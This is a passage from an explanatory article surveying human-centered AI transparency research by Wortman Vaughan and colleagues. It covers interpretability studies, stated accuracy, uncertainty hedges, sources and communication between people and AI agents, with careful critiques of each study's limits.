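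The experiment isolates the effect of presentation well and disproves the general claim that showing people a model's workings can only help them, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. The participants were laypeople who received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, had no financial stake in the price, and used a linear model for one short session. A real estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a tiny apartment. The effect also depends on the goal, since seeing the weights hindered participants trying to price an apartment but helped the researchers find the model's weaknesses. The researchers saw that the model overvalued bathrooms and used this to design the misleading apartments, which would have been harder with a black box.

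Based on this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. The fourth experiment directly supports the first suggestion, but the other two still needed separate tests.

### Data scientists and planted faults

The experts who caught the asthma error had gone looking for problems. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied whether other data scientists would do the same with tools made for the purpose. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach were again co-authors.

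The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built those problems into an exercise for 11 others. The exercise used 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants used a tool that displays GAMs and five used one that computes SHAP values. Each participant received a short tutorial, explored the data and the model, and answered questions about them.

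| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced with 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees split among three names for the same thing | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges, such as 30 to 60 | 3 of 11 |
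| Changes over time | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A request to improve the model using 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

The wording of the questions made the last two problems almost obvious. Participants noticed the other four, which were faults in the data, in only 11 of 44 chances, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

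The missing ages made the model's predictions jump at 38. One GAM user rationalized the jump: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a separate statistical test on age, found that it agreed with the chart, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test used the same faulty data, so the agreement was not evidence that the data were sound. Others trusted the tools because they were popular and free to download. But two participants largely gave up on their tool, one after realizing that the SHAP charts were easy to misread.

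The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. They randomly assigned people to GAM or SHAP charts, in either a normal version or a manipulated one with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who used GAMs answered more questions about the charts correctly, were more confident that they understood them, and found the work less demanding. This favors the GAM tool, but not necessarily GAMs in general, because the two tools drew different charts and the SHAP charts explained a different model. The two models were almost equally accurate (90.7% for the GAM and 90.4% for the other).

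People who saw manipulated charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they used GAMs. They were no less confident in the explanations themselves. (Unlike the paper, Wortman Vaughan's slides report a drop in confidence in the explanations.) They were also no more likely to voice suspicions or to rate the model less ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants rated the model ready to deploy, although nearly half had seen nonsensical charts.

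Only 5.6% of the data scientists could accurately describe the scores on a chart explaining a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for a chart of the whole model. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach distinguish a structural mental model, which lets someone understand how a thing works, from a functional one, which only lets them use it. They suggest that these data scientists had functional models at best. A functional mental model is enough for driving a car, but finding a fault in a machine learning model is more like repairing a car, which requires a structural one.

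Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model, though Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis. There were also exceptions. One participant with two months' experience worried about the jump in the late thirties, while another with four years saw manipulated charts and found nothing suspicious.

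The study shows that explanations do not reliably make data scientists suspicious. It does not show whether explanations make them less suspicious, because every participant had a tool and we don't know how many faults they would have found without one. Wortman Vaughan went further on the 2020 podcast, saying that simply having an explanation made people more confident in the model. Some participants' comments support her, but confirming her claim would require a comparison group without explanations.

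The setting also limits what the study can show about everyday work. The researchers wanted sessions to last no more than an hour, and most of the 11 participants barely knew the census data. People working for months on their own company's records might recognize 38 as the average age and suspect that someone had filled in missing values. They might also feel more pressure to release the model, and would not have a researcher asking pointed questions about age. The survey was even less realistic, because people saw the results of other participants' exploration and could not explore for themselves.

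Both studies tested the tools of their time on data that fit in a spreadsheet. We can learn little from their particular numbers about the explanations that language models write, which Wortman Vaughan studied later.

### Explanations that resemble people's own

Kaur and colleagues concluded that tools should encourage slower thinking and let users ask follow-up questions. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach also worked with David Alvarez-Melis and Hal Daumé III on explanations closer to the ones people give each other. They drew on research showing that people prefer to compare specific possibilities and consider the evidence one step at a time. A doctor might say that a fever points to pneumonia rather than a cold, and then add that chills make pneumonia even more likely.

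Their method uses the weight of evidence, an older statistical measure of how strongly a fact favors one possibility over another. Suppose 80% of pneumonia patients have a fever, compared with 20% of people with colds, so a fever is four times as likely with pneumonia. If chills are twice as likely among feverish pneumonia patients as among feverish people with colds, the two symptoms together favor pneumonia by a factor of eight. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each symptom has its own weight, and the weights can be added. With logarithms to base 2, the fever has a weight of 2, the chills have a weight of 1, and the total is 3.

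This also separates the evidence from what was likely beforehand. If colds were ten times as common as pneumonia, the odds would still slightly favor a cold, at ten to eight. A SHAP chart shows how each feature moves a prediction away from an average, whereas this explanation compares two diagnoses that a doctor is considering. It requires an estimate of how likely a fever is given pneumonia, but many models only estimate how likely pneumonia is given a fever. Wortman Vaughan's slides cite the 2021 version of this work, alongside the study of data scientists, as an example of designing and evaluating methods with the people who will use them.

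## Telling users about accuracy, uncertainty and limits

A doctor who uses a diagnostic program needs to know how often it is wrong and for which patients, even if she never looks at a chart of its evidence. Wortman Vaughan calls this part of transparency "communication", and her example was Microsoft's transparency notes.

These notes are for customers who buy the finished product, while datasheets are for people who work with the data. A hospital choosing software to transcribe consultations must know whether it works for speakers with strong accents, but has little use for a list of the recordings used to build it. The doctors who read the transcripts may never see the note, so the hospital has to warn them or the software has to display the warning.

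A warning also has to lead users to reject incorrect outputs while still accepting correct ones, which Microsoft (2024) calls appropriate reliance on AI. A user who distrusts every output equally avoids the errors but also loses the benefit of the correct outputs.

### A single accuracy figure

The simplest way to tell users how accurate a model is is to give a percentage, which developers usually measure on held-out data, meaning examples they didn't use for training. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how stated accuracy affects laypeople's trust in a model, and whether it still does after they have seen the model at work.

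In the first experiment, 1,994 people on Mechanical Turk predicted whether one person in each of 40 real speed dates would want to see the other again. For each date, they read about the two people and made a prediction, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some participants learned nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on held-out data. All participants saw the same model predictions. After the first 20 dates, they learned their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

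Before people saw the model's actual score, those who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who had read a lower figure or none. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction after disagreeing with it. This fell to 1.4% after they saw the actual score. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

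In two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 people, the researchers varied how often the model was right on the first 20 dates. When it had been right every time, people told it was 90% accurate still followed it more than people told it was 60% accurate. When it had been right only 55% of the time, that difference disappeared. The difference returned when the researchers compared stated accuracies of 90% and 50%, so a high figure could still influence people after a poor performance. People also followed the model more when it had a better record, whatever its stated accuracy.

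The experiments measured trust, but it is hard to say how much trust the model deserved. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate of accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 about one time in eight, and a model that is right 70% of the time will get 16 or more about one time in four. The stated figures came from 500 held-out cases, so they were better evidence than the 20 dates if the new cases resembled the old ones. If they didn't, participants were right to rely on what they saw. Users can't judge the resemblance from a percentage alone, but a description of the cases used to calculate it might help.

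In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (2023), He, Buijsman and Gadiraju found that familiar analogies could help people understand a system's accuracy, but that better understanding did not necessarily improve how they relied on it.

### Why language models are harder to describe

The speed-dating model makes only one kind of prediction, so its accuracy has a clear meaning. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates text by predicting what comes next. Its accuracy is harder to define because people use it for anything from summarizing reports to writing code. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Q. Vera Liao and Wortman Vaughan set out a research agenda for these models.

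They still hold that transparency must suit particular people and goals, and argue that this matters even more here because the people involved are more varied. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product. A developer choosing a model needs to know what it does well. A public figure may worry about how an AI search engine describes her life, and a novelist who wants help with editing has different needs. Someone who generates a poem for fun may need hardly any transparency.

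Liao and Vaughan give several reasons these needs are hard to meet. Even a model's creators cannot fully predict what it can do before they try it. The same prompt can produce different answers, and an update can change a model's behavior without users learning what changed. Companies often keep the training data and weights secret. A product may also combine several models with a search engine and filters, so a change to any part affects the results.

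The paper compares four approaches and does not pick a winner, since the right one depends on who needs the information and why.

| Approach | What it offers | Difficulty with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports | An account of a model's purpose, origins and limits | The possible uses are open-ended, and hand-picked examples can mislead |
| Published evaluations | Results on tests | A base model's results may not hold for a product built on it |
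| Explanations | Reasons for an output | The stated reasons may not match the process that produced the output |
| Uncertainty | A sign of how far to trust an output | The probability of a word differs from the probability that a claim is true |

They illustrate the problem with explanations using an example that Bubeck and colleagues recorded from an early version of GPT-4. The model translated "doctor" into Portuguese with a masculine noun and, when asked why, replied that the masculine form is usually the default. It then listed teaching among the professions whose default is feminine. In a new session, it translated "teacher" with a masculine noun and gave the same explanation, that the masculine is the default. Either explanation sounds reasonable alone, so a user who saw only one would have little reason to doubt it.

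Liao and Vaughan also warn that companies can misuse transparency to shift responsibility onto users. A permanent notice that a chatbot makes mistakes comes close to doing this, because it applies equally to every answer and leaves the user to find the wrong ones. A signal on particular answers, or parts of them, could be more useful.

### Highlighting uncertain code

Wortman Vaughan spoke on "very human challenges" in responsible AI from October 2022 to March 2023, before turning to how to tell users about uncertainty. According to her CV, she gave a talk at Microsoft Research and New York University in March and April 2024 on human-centered transparency and "two studies on uncertainty communication." These were probably her studies with two former interns, Helena Vasconcelos and Sunnie Kim.

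Vasconcelos, Wortman Vaughan and three colleagues studied tools that suggest code as a programmer types. Their paper, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, came out in final form in 2025, but Liao and Vaughan had already described the experiment in their research agenda. Thirty programmers worked with three kinds of suggestions. One had no highlighting, one highlighted the pieces of code that the language model had been least likely to generate, and one highlighted the pieces that programmers were most likely to edit, according to a separate model trained on past edits.

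Highlighting likely edits helped the programmers work more efficiently, and they preferred it. Highlighting improbable code brought little benefit, possibly because a model's probabilities don't reliably identify errors. A model might split its probability between "total" and "sum" as a variable name, giving each a low probability although either would work. It might also give a common mistake a high probability because the mistake appears so often in its training data. Highlighting based on those probabilities would draw the programmer's attention to the harmless name instead of the bug.

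The programmers also preferred highlights on meaningful blocks of code, and preferred rough indications to exact numbers. The study was small and exploratory, and its reported benefits were in efficiency and preference, which don't show how often programmers accepted faulty code. Predicting edits also requires records of what earlier users changed, which a new product won't have.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

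A chatbot can express uncertainty in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this on 404 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing.

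One group saw the answers as they were. For two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The last group had no AI. The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates for each group.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
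|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the gain appeared to come from people accepting fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges shifted agreement and accuracy in the same directions, but those differences could be due to chance.

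When the researchers directly compared the group shown first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") with the group shown impersonal ones ("It's not clear"), they found no reliable difference in agreement or accuracy, so the results don't show that first-person hedges work better. Within each group, the impersonal hedge had the clearer effect on agreement. People agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, compared with 79.5% and 73.4% in the first-person group. The one reliable difference between the groups in the table was that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, so a company might hesitate to adopt them even if they help.

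The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). The hedges may have made them more careful with all the answers. But they reported searching the internet more often after a hedged answer (34.1% of the time) than after an unhedged one (23%).

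General caution helps when half the answers are wrong, but it could do harm with a more accurate system. Suppose that hedging leads people to reject an extra 20% of wrong answers and an extra 2% of right ones. Over 1,000 yes-or-no questions, people using a system that is right half the time would avoid 100 mistakes and make 10 new ones. With a system that is right 95% of the time, they would avoid 10 mistakes and make 19 new ones. Such a system needs well-calibrated hedges, which appear mostly where the answer is likely to be wrong. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier research often found language models overconfident.

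In its design guidance, Microsoft Research now gives first-person hedges as an example of how to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users. One sample phrase in the guidance is "I am 60% confident that," although none of the hedges in the experiment contained a number. Researchers are still working out which part of an answer to mark for uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) adapts the medical task to compare uncertainty shown for single words, reasoning steps and the whole response.

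### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The medical experiment exposed a problem with another common safeguard, links to sources. Participants who had access to the AI reported basing about two-thirds of their answers on their own reading of the linked pages, but they clicked on a link only about a third of the time. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the pages. Links might encourage people to check an answer, or they might just make it look trustworthy.

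Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran two studies for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In the first, they watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. When ChatGPT's first answer was right, people ultimately agreed with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they still agreed in 9 of 13. Encouraging them to try follow-up prompts changed few answers. Checking sources or noticing a contradiction seemed to help. In one case, ChatGPT's output included the claims that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each had hosted twice.

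The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, who answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's answer could be right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links, and each participant saw each of the eight combinations once. The explanations gave supporting details, such as the populations of Brazil and the continent, but did not necessarily reflect how the model had produced the answer.

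Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced agreement with wrong ones. Both made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. That is a drawback when Theta's answer is wrong, since some participants in the first study had found the truth by asking more questions.

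People accepted a wrong answer less often when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers relied on contradictions that occurred naturally instead of adding or removing them. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and those three may have been less convincing for other reasons.

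Kim and colleagues suggest giving users accurate, relevant sources and highlighting contradictions for them. Both suggestions are plausible, but the experiment's conditions favored sources. Participants could not search for themselves and had only eight questions to answer, whereas someone hurrying through a day's work may not open the links. Highlighting contradictions also doesn't help when an explanation is consistent but false.

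### From answers to agents

In these experiments, the person always made the final decision. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, may act before anyone has checked its work. On October 10, 2025, at a workshop of the COLM conference on language models, Wortman Vaughan spoke about communication between people and agents and how interpretability researchers could improve it. She had already written about the subject in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, a 2024 working paper with Gagan Bansal and six others.

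An agent and its user need to give each other information. Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a flight to Chicago for a Monday meeting. She needs to tell the agent her budget, whether she would rather arrive on Sunday night, and whether it may buy a nonrefundable ticket. The agent needs to tell her which flight it is about to buy while she can still stop it, because a hedge in its final message would come too late to save her money. Afterward, it needs to tell her whether the booking went through and whether it changed anything else, such as her hotel reservation.

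Liao and Vaughan pointed out in 2023 that explaining an AI's purchase may involve the shopping service as well as the language model. The explanation may need to cover what the service had for sale, at what price, and how the model came to request a particular item. If an agent booked an expensive flight, the cause could be a poor choice by the model or a cheaper airline missing from the booking site. The traveler would need to give new instructions in the first case and use a different site in the second.

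Wortman Vaughan widened the subject again on December 2, 2025, with her keynote *Can Generative AI Deepen Our Own Thinking* at the 20th workshop of Women in Machine Learning, an organization she co-founded. She said beforehand that she would discuss appropriate reliance, human agency and critical thought. The topic fits her current interests, since she says on her home page that she is especially interested in AI that augments human abilities rather than replacing them.

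Wortman Vaughan announced no new talk of her own on Bluesky in the first months of 2026, but in April she recommended one by her co-author Sachita Nishal on how AI writing tools affect journalists' agency. Wortman Vaughan described agency as journalists' ability to exercise independent judgment in line with their values. It can suffer even when reliance is appropriate. An editor who accepts a series of accurate AI headlines meets Microsoft's definition of appropriate reliance, because the outputs are correct, but may stop asking whether the story deserves a different emphasis. An experiment that scores yes-or-no answers as right or wrong would not detect this loss.
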